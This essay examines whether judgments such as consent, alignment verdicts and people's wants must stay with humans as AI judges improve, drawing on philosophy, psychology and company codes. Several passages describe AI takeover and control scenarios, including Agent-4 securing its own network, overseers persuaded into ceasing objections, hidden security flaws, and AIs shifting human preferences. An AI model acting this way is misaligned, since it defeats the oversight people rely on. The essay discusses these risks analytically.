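# Whether any kind of judgment must stay with humans as AI judges improve

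## What it means to hand a judgment to a machine

An AI judge is an AI model that people use to evaluate something, such as an answer, an action or another AI model. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use AI judges to grade written answers. Increasingly, they also use AI judges to grade conduct, by having one model read the log of what another model did during a long task and flag the steps that broke a rule.

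People disagree about how much judgment to hand to machines as AI judges improve. Some believe that certain judgments belong to humans by their nature, above all judgments about what humans want and whether an AI system is faithful to it. Others would hand over any judgment once a machine makes it better than people do. The disagreement has reached the general press, where Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, wrote that the world is nearing a point at which key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

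### AI judges and alignment

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its chatbot replies to people who have missed a dose of a medicine. A pharmacist writes four criteria and gives each a weight. The reply should ask which medicine it was (4 points), warn against doubling the next dose without advice (3), explain when to call a doctor (2) and stay under 150 words (1). The developer gives a second model the question, the chatbot's reply and the criteria. The second model marks each criterion as met or not met and adds a line of explanation. A reply that meets everything except the warning scores 7 out of 10.

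The developer can average such scores over thousands of questions to compare two versions of the chatbot. It can also use the scores in training, which shifts the chatbot toward replies that score well. The judge's errors do more harm in training, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

Much of the judgment in this example stays with a person. The pharmacist decided what a good reply contains and how much each part counts, and the model decided only whether a given reply contained each part. A developer can leave more to the model by asking it which of two replies is better, without giving it any criteria.

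AI judges are attractive mainly because they can evaluate more outputs than people can, since no staff could read everything a widely used model produces. *AI Code of Conduct*, by the language model developer AI21, describes a first phase of broad machine evaluation and a second phase in which people evaluate outputs. The machine phase gives AI21 the test coverage it wants and spares its staff some disturbing material, while the human phase verifies that the model behaves as intended. Delegation means letting an AI judge's verdict stand without a human making the same judgment. In an arrangement like AI21's, the company delegates the verdict on any output that only the machine evaluates.

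An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want or value, even when nobody is checking. Developers acknowledge that they may not achieve alignment. *Claude's Constitution*, for example, sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and concedes that Claude's behavior may not always match them. A judgment that a system is or is not aligned therefore covers more than the pharmacist's checklist. Anyone can read a reply and see whether it contains a warning, but a sample of good behavior, however large, does not settle what the system will do in situations outside the sample.

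### "Not yet" and "never"

People who object to a machine making some judgment may mean that machines are not yet reliable enough, an objection that better models could remove. Or they may mean that a human should make the judgment however good machines become. To find out which they mean, one can ask whether a human should still make the judgment if a machine made fewer mistakes than the best human judge on every kind of case. Those who answer no are objecting only to the reliability of current machines.

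In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) proposes a boundary between fact-based decisions and judgment-based ones. Whether a tumor is cancerous is a fact-based question, and he would use the more accurate tool without hesitation. He compares such decisions to chess. Humans were best until the 1990s, when the computer Deep Blue beat the best human player. For a while a good human paired with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the best computer wins on its own. Schneier expects AI eventually to pull ahead in the same way on fact-based tasks generally. He classes immigration policy as judgment-based, along with a conflict between one person's right to play music and a neighbor's right to quiet. In his view, such questions have no single right answer and depend on what a society values.

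Schneier calls justice "inherently a human quality", which is a claim in principle. But he closes by predicting that fundamental value judgments will "likely" remain with people, and that prediction could be wrong. Keith Douglas, a reader, raised this in a comment under the essay. If the claim means only that people are better at some questions, or that hard questions call for caution, Douglas thought its defenders should say so. They would then need a reply when somebody claims a system does better on an ethical or political matter. He added that people used to think grandmaster chess was out of reach for machines too.

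Other readers questioned where the line between facts and values falls. One observed that even if evidence showed that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, a society might still find the remaining deaths less acceptable, so a question that looks factual can also involve values. Another argued, conversely, that once a society has decided how to combine its members' values, the question of which immigration policy is best probably does have an objective answer, and AI might find it more easily than people would. Schneier partly agrees, since he pictures people working out the rules and machines applying them and sending back the hard cases. If so, people keep the choice of the rules, which is much less than he includes under "judgment".

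### Three grounds for "never"

An argument that some judgments must in principle stay with humans needs a reason that holds however much machines improve. People give three such reasons, which are largely unrelated.

The most direct reason to keep a judgment with humans is that the human verdict makes the thing true. A patient consents to an operation by agreeing to it, so a machine that predicted the agreement perfectly would still leave the surgeon without consent. The machine's accuracy doesn't matter, because until the patient agrees, there is no consent for it to detect. How many judgments work like consent is a separate question, and many that seem to may turn out to be reports of existing facts, which means they can be wrong.

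A different worry is that nobody could check the machine. People who hand over a judgment want evidence that the machine makes it well. The best evidence is an outcome check, which is a later fact, independent of the judge, that shows whether the verdict was right. For example, a biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly. There may never be such a fact to show whether a policy was just, or whether an AI system would behave well in circumstances that have never occurred. Even if a machine were right about such things every time, people would still lack grounds for relying on it. This objection is about what people can know, so it supports never handing over a judgment only if an outcome check can never come. It also applies to human judges, whose verdicts on the same questions are just as hard to test.

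Critics add that when an AI judges another AI system, the two may share training data, methods or a manufacturer, and therefore the same blind spots or, at worst, the same hidden aims. This objection applies to judgments about alignment but hardly at all to reading scans.

Fairness and democratic consent are a separate reason to keep a judgment with humans. A person may have a claim to a human decision-maker, or the public to a say in the decision, even where a machine would decide more accurately. Because the reasons are independent, answering one can leave the others unanswered. A new way of checking verdicts would not address consent. Using an AI judge that shares no origin with the model it grades would weaken the objection about self-certification, but its verdicts might be no easier to check.

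### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft he posted for comment in March 2026. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI system not to do them serious harm, even though it could if it chose to. They hand over decisions when they let the system decide on its own, or when a person formally approves each step but in practice accepts whatever the system recommends.

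People can hand trust to an AI while still making the decisions themselves. Kokotajlo's small example is his own use of Claude to write most of a codebase. He still decided how to structure the software, but the model could have planted security flaws that he would not have noticed. Later he accepted the model's suggestions about structure too, and so handed over decisions as well. His large example comes from September 2027 in the scenario, when a fictional company has given a system called Agent-4 the job of designing and aligning its successor. Agent-4 runs as many thousands of copies and helps to secure its own network. From about then, the AIs are on course to take over if they are disloyal, yet for months afterward executives and politicians still argue about what to do and issue orders, which the AIs obey.

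Kokotajlo imagines people handing over decisions without trust by letting AIs make every important choice while human and machine monitors watch them closely enough that a takeover attempt would fail. He finds this hard to picture for a whole society, so he tends to think that people would hand over decisions somewhat after they hand over trust. At a small scale, it is common to hand over decisions without trust. For example, a program may make the final decision on meeting room assignments, where a bad choice could do little harm.

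Formal authority is a poor guide to who is deciding. Kokotajlo compares the situation to a child king with a trusted vizier: the king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor should study the vizier. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a human committee keeps the power to object to an AI's plans. Each time it objects, the AI patiently explains the committee's mistake and the members agree, so they eventually stop objecting. A reviewer who confirms every grade from an AI judge without forming a view of the answer has delegated the judgment in much the same way, whatever the review is called. A commenter on the post suggested a subtler version, "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision personally but relies on an AI's briefings. A company that uses an AI judge's scores to choose which model to release comes close to that.

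Handing over trust and handing over decisions require different evidence. Kokotajlo's first approximation is that handing over trust requires a trustworthy AI, one that will not lie, scheme or refuse to step down. Handing over decisions requires more, and he compares it to a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and follow every instruction, yet have values or a taste for risk that would take the organization somewhere the board does not want to go. Evidence that an AI is honest and obedient would therefore support handing over trust but would not be enough to justify handing over decisions. Another commenter thought the larger obstacles to handing over decisions were whether AIs would be wise at tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as setting an AI company's safety strategy, and whether they would really try to do them well.

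Kokotajlo would hand over trust or decisions when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He expects powerful actors to hand over trust too early and decisions too late, though he is not confident of it. One commenter called his terms slippery, because a company's employees could wreck it if they all acted together, yet few people would say its shareholders had handed trust over to them. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight remains, how good the checks and balances are, and whether one AI holds power or several competing ones do. Kokotajlo accepted part of this and asked for better terms. The objection to "trust" is a reasonable one, because trust comes in degrees and has no agreed threshold, so two people could accept the same facts about a system and disagree about whether anyone had handed trust over.

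### What companies reserve to people

AI companies have begun to put such reservations in writing. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a set of rules for its in-house models. According to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), the code's core idea is that people matter more than AI. Models must stay within the bounds their operators request and may not expand their goals on their own. They may not resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorized people, and any AI system they pass work to must have limits at least as strict. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must treat any violation of the code as a failure, a rule meant for systems that might go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation and plans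 to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

These rules keep goal-setting and the power to stop a model with humans. Microsoft can still have one model grade another as much as it likes. In Kokotajlo's terms, the rules restrict the handover of decisions. They do less to reduce how much Microsoft must trust its models, because if a model could break the rules unnoticed, Microsoft would still be relying on it to follow them.

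Two days after the draft appeared, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, gave the position a firmer basis in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He described AIs as systems that pursue goals set by humans and have no consciousness or preferences of their own, and wrote that they must remain so if humanity is to flourish. This restriction is a "never" because no gain in accuracy would lift it. But he defends it partly on safety grounds, arguing that a system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. That argument rests on a prediction about how such systems would behave, so evidence could count for or against it.

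OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI reports investing in ways to gather public feedback, to help keep humanity in control of how AI behavior is shaped. This case for human control rests more on democratic consent than on doubt about what machines can do.

Written rules also create judging work. If every violation of a code counts as a failure, someone has to look for violations in more conversations and task logs than people can read. A company that reserves the choice of goals for humans may well rely on an AI judge to check whether its models have followed that rule.

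## When a verdict makes something true and when it reports it

A constitutive verdict makes something true. When an owner names a boat, the boat has that name because the owner chose it, and there was no earlier fact about its name for the owner to get wrong. A reporting verdict describes what is already the case, so it can be wrong, as when a surveyor misreads the tape and gets the boat's length wrong.

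One argument that a judgment belongs to humans is that the human verdict makes the thing true. Only constitutive verdicts can support this argument. They are easy to misidentify because people tend to assume that a verdict nobody can overturn cannot be wrong.

### Final rulings that are still wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed why that assumption fails in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a game whose players at first apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. From then on a player's view of the score has no effect on the result, and in that sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk, dishonest or mistaken scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the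 run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. That scorer cannot be mistaken, because no other standard determines the score. A player who disputes the score in ordinary cricket is applying the same rule as the scorer, only unofficially, whereas a player in scorer's discretion could only predict what the scorer will say.

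An ordinary scorer's ruling therefore sets the official score and reports whether the batsman ran. It sets the score because the players have agreed to accept the scorer's rulings. They could agree to accept a machine's rulings instead, as some sports have done with umpiring, and they would then want to know how often its reports were right.

Hart adds that a game can survive some bad rulings, but if they become frequent and the players go on accepting them, the players are eventually no longer playing cricket. Something similar could happen with an AI judge. Suppose a company adopts one to estimate how much its chatbot's replies help users. If the staff stop comparing the scores with what happens to users, people at the company will come to use "helpful" to mean whatever the judge scores highly.

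Rules also leave gaps. The law of negligence requires reasonable care, and Hart points out that nobody can work out in advance what that demands in every situation. A court that decides a new kind of case partly settles what reasonable care is. Hart accepts that courts make some law in this way, but he denies that this makes all judging scorer's discretion. In *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Shiner (2011) defends Hart's account against the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In one of Dworkin's examples, a sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol can pick the wrong five. If he is ordered to pick any five he likes, he cannot, although his choice may still be foolish or unfair. Whether a judge can be mistaken likewise depends partly on the judge's instructions.

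### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (available in English at the Perseus Digital Library), Euthyphro proposes that the holy is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether the gods' love makes them holy. A list of examples could not settle this, because the gods love exactly the holy things on either answer. Euthyphro eventually agrees that the gods love holy things because they are holy. Socrates replies that Euthyphro has then named something that happens to holy things without explaining what holiness is.

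Evidence that an AI judge agrees with human judges has the same limitation. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the humans' verdicts created the facts or whether the humans and the AI both detected facts that already existed.

### Facts that depend on human responses

Some facts seem to depend on people without depending on any one person's decision, and color is the usual example. In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts like red. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, explains the basic idea that a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions, and that people can know this just by understanding the concept. Normal conditions have to be described independently of the answer. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, shows that if "normal" means "whatever conditions make people judge correctly",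 the formula is trivially true of squareness as well, so it doesn't identify anything special about red.

Crispin Wright used Plato's question to separate the two cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he asks whether people's best judgments, formed in good conditions, determine the facts or only track them. On Wright's account, an attentive person with normal sight who looks at a nearby object in good daylight is the final authority on its color. For shape, measurement takes precedence over sight. If correct measurement shows that a tabletop's sides are clearly unequal, the tabletop is not square, however it looks. People know only from experience that looks and measurements usually match.

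Wright also requires that nothing else explain the match between judgment and fact equally well. This condition is needed because a judge who cannot be mistaken may still be reporting a fact rather than making it true. For example, people who judge that they are in pain are right because they feel it directly, not because their judgment creates the pain.

Johnston and Philip Pettit disagree about what explains the formula for red. On the theory Johnston explored, redness is a thing's disposition to look red to people. He came to think that few concepts work this way, partly because people want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red. If being red is just being disposed to look red, that no longer seems to be a causal explanation. Pettit holds that human responses determine which property the word "red" names, but the property itself may be entirely physical, such as the way a surface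 reflects light. People identify that property by comparing impressions and discounting those caused by poor light or faulty eyesight. An instrument could then detect redness, even though nobody would have had a word for it without human eyes. In *Siding with Euthyphro*, Ásta (2010) argues for a stronger link. She claims that, given certain assumptions, a concept's response-dependence can show that people's responses confer the property itself.

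All these theories leave room for individual error. People with color blindness misjudge colors that depend, in general, on how things look to people.

### Testing five verdicts

A practical test is to ask whether this judge could be mistaken and, if so, by what standard.

A patient who agrees to surgery may be mistaken about whether the operation will help, but cannot be mistaken in the same way about having agreed. English law separates these two questions. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people who cannot decide for themselves, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide. The agreement counts as consent only if the patient can understand the relevant information, among other conditions, and a doctor can be wrong about whether the patient has that ability. So consent is constitutive, but a verdict on whether its conditions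 are met is a reporting one.

Forgiving is harder to classify because philosophers disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one group of theories on which forgiving means overcoming resentment or similar feelings. On these theories, a victim can sincerely say "I forgive you" and be wrong, as strong resentment that soon returns and persists would show. Other philosophers compare forgiving to cancelling a debt, so that saying the words releases the wrongdoer whatever the victim later feels. Bennett (2026) notes in *The Role of Emotion in Forgiveness* that people sometimes cite the close tie between forgiveness and emotion against this second view. The same words could well both release the wrongdoer and report a change of heart, in which case only the report could be false.

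A jury's guilty verdict resembles the scorer's ruling. It makes the defendant guilty in law, and it reports that the defendant committed the crime. The report is judged against what actually happened, which is why a conviction can be wrongful. When a jury has to decide whether someone took reasonable care in a situation unlike any earlier case, its verdict may also help set the standard of care.

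Whether a joke is funny depends on whether it tends to amuse people. No single person's verdict makes it funny, so a critic who calls it hopeless can be mistaken. It is much less clear that the whole audience could be mistaken, provided its members understood the joke and were in a mood to listen.

A pathologist who calls a tumor malignant is reporting on the tumor. People chose what "malignant" means, just as they chose the rules of cricket, but that choice doesn't determine whether a particular tumor will invade the tissue around it. As with shape, better measurements take precedence over how the tumor looks to an expert, and the later course of the disease can show that the expert was wrong.

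### The argument from constitution

The case for reserving some judgments to humans on this ground has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Human responses make some facts true.
2. A machine's response is not a human response.
3. Therefore a machine cannot settle those facts.

Consent and elections are enough to establish the first premise. Its supporters often want it to cover moral questions too, but there it is much weaker. Wright concluded that moral value does not work like color. Good conditions for judging color can be described without saying what color anything is, but good conditions for judging a cruel remark include a judge with sound moral sense, and deciding who has that is already a moral question. Yates cites Simon Blackburn's objection that if everyone came to approve of cruelty to animals, cruelty would not become acceptable; people would have become worse. One reply is that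 only people's actual, present responses count, so a later change in people would not change what is right. Peter Railton objects that this makes some moral changes impossible to understand. He imagines a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. The reply to Blackburn implies that those people have become blind to a real value, when they may just have come to live differently.

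Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to show, rather than assume, that human responses settle a question such as immigration policy, which Schneier would leave to people.

The second premise is hard to deny. The argument's weakness is the word "settle", which can mean either making something true or finding out whether it is true. The argument also assumes that when human responses make something true, the person concerned must give a new response each time.

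### Lent powers

People regularly let others exercise constitutive powers for them. A shareholder who cannot attend a meeting can appoint a proxy to decide how to vote, and that vote counts as the shareholder's even if the shareholder never thought about the question. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult can sign a lasting power of attorney naming someone to make health decisions if the adult loses the ability to make them. If the attorney then agrees to an operation, the surgeon has valid consent even though the patient has not responded to the proposal.

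In these examples a human receives the power, but that is not always necessary. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a US federal law from 2000, the E-SIGN Act, under which contracts made through an "electronic agent", such as a computer program, can bind the person behind it. A company's purchasing program can thus commit the company to terms no employee has read.

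A defender of the argument can reply that the power still comes from a human. That is true and it matters, but the necessary human response is then granting the power, which gives no reason why a human must make each decision afterward.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives nobody authority to consent to marriage or sexual relations on another person's behalf, or to decide how that person votes in a public election. Yet an attorney can consent to surgery for someone, and that consent makes something true just as consent to marriage does, so this feature cannot justify treating the two differently. The Act also requires an attorney for health decisions to be an adult individual, which rules out a machine, but Parliament could change that rule without changing what consent is.

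Forgiveness suggests a deeper limit on what can be delegated to AI judges. Fritz and Miller, in *A Standing Asymmetry Between Blame and Forgiveness*, argue that people who lack standing, meaning that it is not their place, can still blame someone but cannot forgive them. *The Standing to Forgive* treats the standing to forgive as a power to change what people owe one another, and allows that a third party may sometimes have it. A victim could perhaps authorize someone else to forgive if forgiving only releases the wrongdoer from a debt, but not if it also requires the victim's own resentment to fade.

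Lending a power can also make it possible to get a choice wrong when no one could have called it mistaken before. Patients who can decide for themselves may refuse an operation for a bad reason or for none. An attorney deciding for a patient must act in the patient's best interests, and may misjudge them. Much like Hart's scorer, the attorney has authority to decide and a standard to meet. A machine that held such a power would be in the same position, so its accuracy would become a good reason for or against lending it the power, even though accuracy was irrelevant to whether the patient had consented.

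### Reporting what humans have made so

The other objection is that a machine can detect a human-made fact without making it true itself. Public opinion consists of what people think, but a pollster can measure it. Similarly, a program can check whether a patient has signed a consent form, or count how often an audience laughs.

A poll on the eve of an election might predict every vote correctly, but it would not elect anyone, because a vote, like consent, is something a person does. A joke, by contrast, can be funny before anyone has heard it, just as a tomato in a dark cupboard can be red. If a machine could reliably tell what would amuse people, it could correctly call a new joke funny before anyone had laughed at it.

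After both objections, a narrower conclusion remains. If a fact consists of a person's act, that person has to perform it or give someone or something else the power to do so, however accurate machines become. A machine might hold delegated power and even pass it on, but the person whose power it is has to grant it first. If a fact consists of how people tend to respond, a machine may judge it, but human responses remain the standard for whether the machine is right. People would have to keep responding, at least often enough to notice when the machine's judgments no longer matched their responses.

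A developer can declare an AI system aligned and be wrong, so the verdict reports whether the system is aligned and doesn't make it so. On these grounds, machines could give the verdict too. But the verdict is partly about what people want, and it is less clear whether people can be wrong when they say what they themselves want.

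## Whether people have the last word on what they want

Suppose a widower's house has become too big for him. He tells his children that he wants to stay, but then signs the lease on a flat near his daughter, mostly because she went to so much trouble to find it. He doesn't know that her employer is about to send her abroad. If he knew that, and had thought calmly about stairs and his bad hip, he would rent a ground-floor flat in his own street. Yet a year from now he would be happiest in a retirement village, where he would make friends and take up bowls, though the idea appals him now.

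Each of these homes is in some sense the one he wants. He says he wants the house, but he chooses the flat near his daughter. If he were informed and reflective, he would choose the flat in his own street, and he would approve of the village once he had moved there. Even if he knew everything, the home he would choose could differ from the one he would later approve of. A friend could correctly tell him that he would come to love the village, and he could still decline because he doesn't want to become a man who is happy there.

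An AI judge that rates whether a housing adviser served the widower's wants will therefore reach different verdicts depending on which sense of "want" it uses. He can also be more wrong about what he wants in some senses than in others.

### Deciding and discovering

First-person authority is the special weight a person's own word carries about what they want or think. People might have this authority only because they know their own minds better than others do. If so, a machine that detected their wants and thoughts more accurately than they do could take over that authority.

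Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives a different explanation. "I don't know what I want" can mean that a person has a definite desire but hasn't identified it. More often, the person is still choosing between options and has no settled desire to identify. Such people end their uncertainty by making up their minds, and what they then say they want is true because they have decided, much as a statement of intention is.

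Moran supports this by looking at how people answer questions about themselves. Someone who wants to know whether they believe a war is coming thinks about governments and armies, because the reasons for believing it are out in the world. In the same way, people often answer "Is this what I really want?" by considering what is worth wanting. This does not work for desires like hunger, which simply arrive and have to be dealt with like any other fact. But someone who wants to change jobs normally stops wanting to when they learn that the new job involves heavier lifting and a more toxic workplace. Moran calls such desires "judgment-sensitive" and thinks that people act mostly on these. They all depend on reasons, though few come from explicit deliberation.

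His most useful argument for the question of delegation concerns perfect evidence. A woman in therapy may become convinced that she feels betrayed by someone, although she finds no betrayal when she thinks about what that person did. Moran supposes that her knowledge of her own attitudes becomes instant, complete and certain. She could then report the feeling without error, but she still could not express it as her own view of what the person did, because that view would have no effect on what she felt. He compares her position to reading a mind that happens to be her own. A machine with a flawless model of the widower would be in much the same position, because it could know what he will decide but could not make the decision as him.

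Moran accepts that people can be wrong about themselves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone announces that he is going to bed at midnight and a friend replies that he never keeps such resolutions. The friend may well be right about what will happen, and the speaker cannot ignore the evidence. Likewise, when the widower says he wants to stay in his house and then signs a lease elsewhere, the lease is evidence that he had not made up his mind, or that he has since changed it. He has authority over what he decides to want, but not over why he wants it or whether he will enjoy it. Psychologists have found that people make large errors about both causes and choices.

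### Why people think they chose

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

People also named causes that had no effect. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 percent said it had lowered at least one. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, and are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers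 may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Later attempts to reproduce the position effect have had mixed results. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the original shares as 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent from left to right. It cites one replication with mixed results and another, using athletic socks, that found the bias only when shoppers were short of time. In Californian supermarkets, shoppers facing three rows of the same product took 52 percent of items from the middle. Nakajima and colleagues found a right-side bias in Japanese supermarkets and a cafeteria. Position often matters, but the favored position varies, and counts of the items people took cannot show whether they knew that position had affected their choice.

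*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in a philosophy journal, disputes the usual reading of the stockings study. It argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings and choosing one, but not know that their position had influenced the comparison. This objection leaves room for a good deal of self-knowledge, but the shoppers' explanations were still wrong, because they credited the stockings with differences in quality that did not exist.

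There is also better evidence on ordinary choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size and traffic for the homes, and then said how much each attribute had counted. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, puts the typical range in earlier research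 at 0.40 to 0.70.

Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and guess the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants themselves, which suggests the participants knew something their choices alone did not reveal. This result does not establish how accurate a machine would be with the same record or a longer one.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. The participants choosing homes had a list of considerations in front of them and reported those they had weighed as reasons. The shoppers had responded to something none of them would have accepted as a reason. People seem to know fairly well what they count in favor of an option, but much less about influences they would not accept as reasons.

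### Defending a choice one did not make

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time. Even counting every later sign of suspicion, they detected no more than 26 percent.

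Many participants then explained why they had chosen the face they had in fact turned down, and some cited features that only that face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and people detected at most a third of the switches. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they caught no more than half.

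*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025) challenges this research. In its experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong photograph on eight trials. They objected to 56 percent of the switches at once. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked which trials it had affected. Counting both immediate and later reports, participants identified 92 percent of the switches. Of the ten participants who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Participants' pupils also widened both after switches they let pass and after switches they reported.

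The results for faces were less clear. In a second experiment, 23 people reported 60 percent of the switches at once. They later identified only 29 percent of the switches they had not reported at first, bringing the total to 72 percent. Wider pupils may show that the brain registered something odd, but not that the person knew what it was. The social setting matters, since *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. But politeness cannot be the whole explanation, because some people still accepted options they had not chosen when Gabriel, Johansson and Hall (2022) told them to look for false feedback in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*.

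The 13 percent figure therefore probably exaggerates how little people know about their own choices, but it is still a good reason to be cautious about their explanations. Of the ten silent participants in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not picked. An AI judge that used such explanations to learn what people want would be relying on made-up reasons, whether or not the speakers knew they were made up.

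### Preferences that depend on the question

All these experiments assume that people had a preference to report. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people may sometimes have none. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. For example, one bet might give a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the other a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each bet separately, put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

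Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect would disappear with proper incentives, but it persisted. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the chance of winning. Slovic and others came to describe such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent.

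Moran could accept that people form preferences when someone asks. But on his account they should form them in response to reasons, and being asked for a price rather than a choice is no reason to prefer either bet. The gambler who gives both answers has made two opposite decisions, and his word alone cannot settle which one counts. Because the type of question affects the answer, whoever writes the question also has power over what people prefer, and that includes an AI system, which might shift their preferences over time.

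### The better-informed self

One response to these problems is to give the last word to an improved version of the person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who reasons without error and has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's theory clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

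The improved self advises the actual self, and need not want for itself what it advises. Michael Smith, who develops a similar theory of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gives the example of a squash player who has just lost badly. If he were perfectly calm, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he is so angry that he would hit the winner with his racket if he went near him, so his calm self would advise him to leave the court.

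David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that anyone could be informed enough to do this job. To compare whole lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives, such as that of a person raised in a closed religious community, depend on ignorance of the alternatives. The adviser would have to forget the other lives to experience that one as the person does, and could then no longer compare them.

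Connie Rosati (1995) worries in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that someone who had absorbed all that information might have changed so much that the actual person would have no reason to defer to them. The widower, for example, may not care what a man with the memories of a thousand lives would advise.

These objections are strongest when the theory requires full information. The widower needs to know about his daughter's transfer and his hip, and if a version of himself who knew those two things gave him advice, he would probably recognize it as his own. A modest version of the theory is still plausible for decisions like his, where a few facts would change the answer. It is much harder to defend for a choice such as whether to have children, because having them may change what the person cares about.

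### Extrapolating everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed having a very powerful AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on it. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who understands Fred's purpose will hand him box B. He extends this to what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

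The proposal was meant to stop a small group of programmers from permanently fixing their own values in place. It describes a target but not how to compute it. Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply to it too, and it faces a further problem, which is that people's wishes might not converge however much they learned. Smith expects fully rational people to agree about what to do in the same circumstances. If he is wrong, the AI might have little to act on.

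Fred can open box B and see the diamond, but no check that simple would show that a machine had extrapolated humanity's wishes correctly, and the people whose wishes it extrapolated would not have voted on the result. Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and veto it, but not change it. That would give the last word back to a human, though only to one person.

### Removed or postponed

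On any of these theories, what a person says now is evidence of what they want but doesn't settle it. A machine could in principle weigh that evidence better than the person does. The standard still comes from the person, because the question is what they would want given how they are disposed to respond to the facts, which is a different question from what the machine judges best for them.

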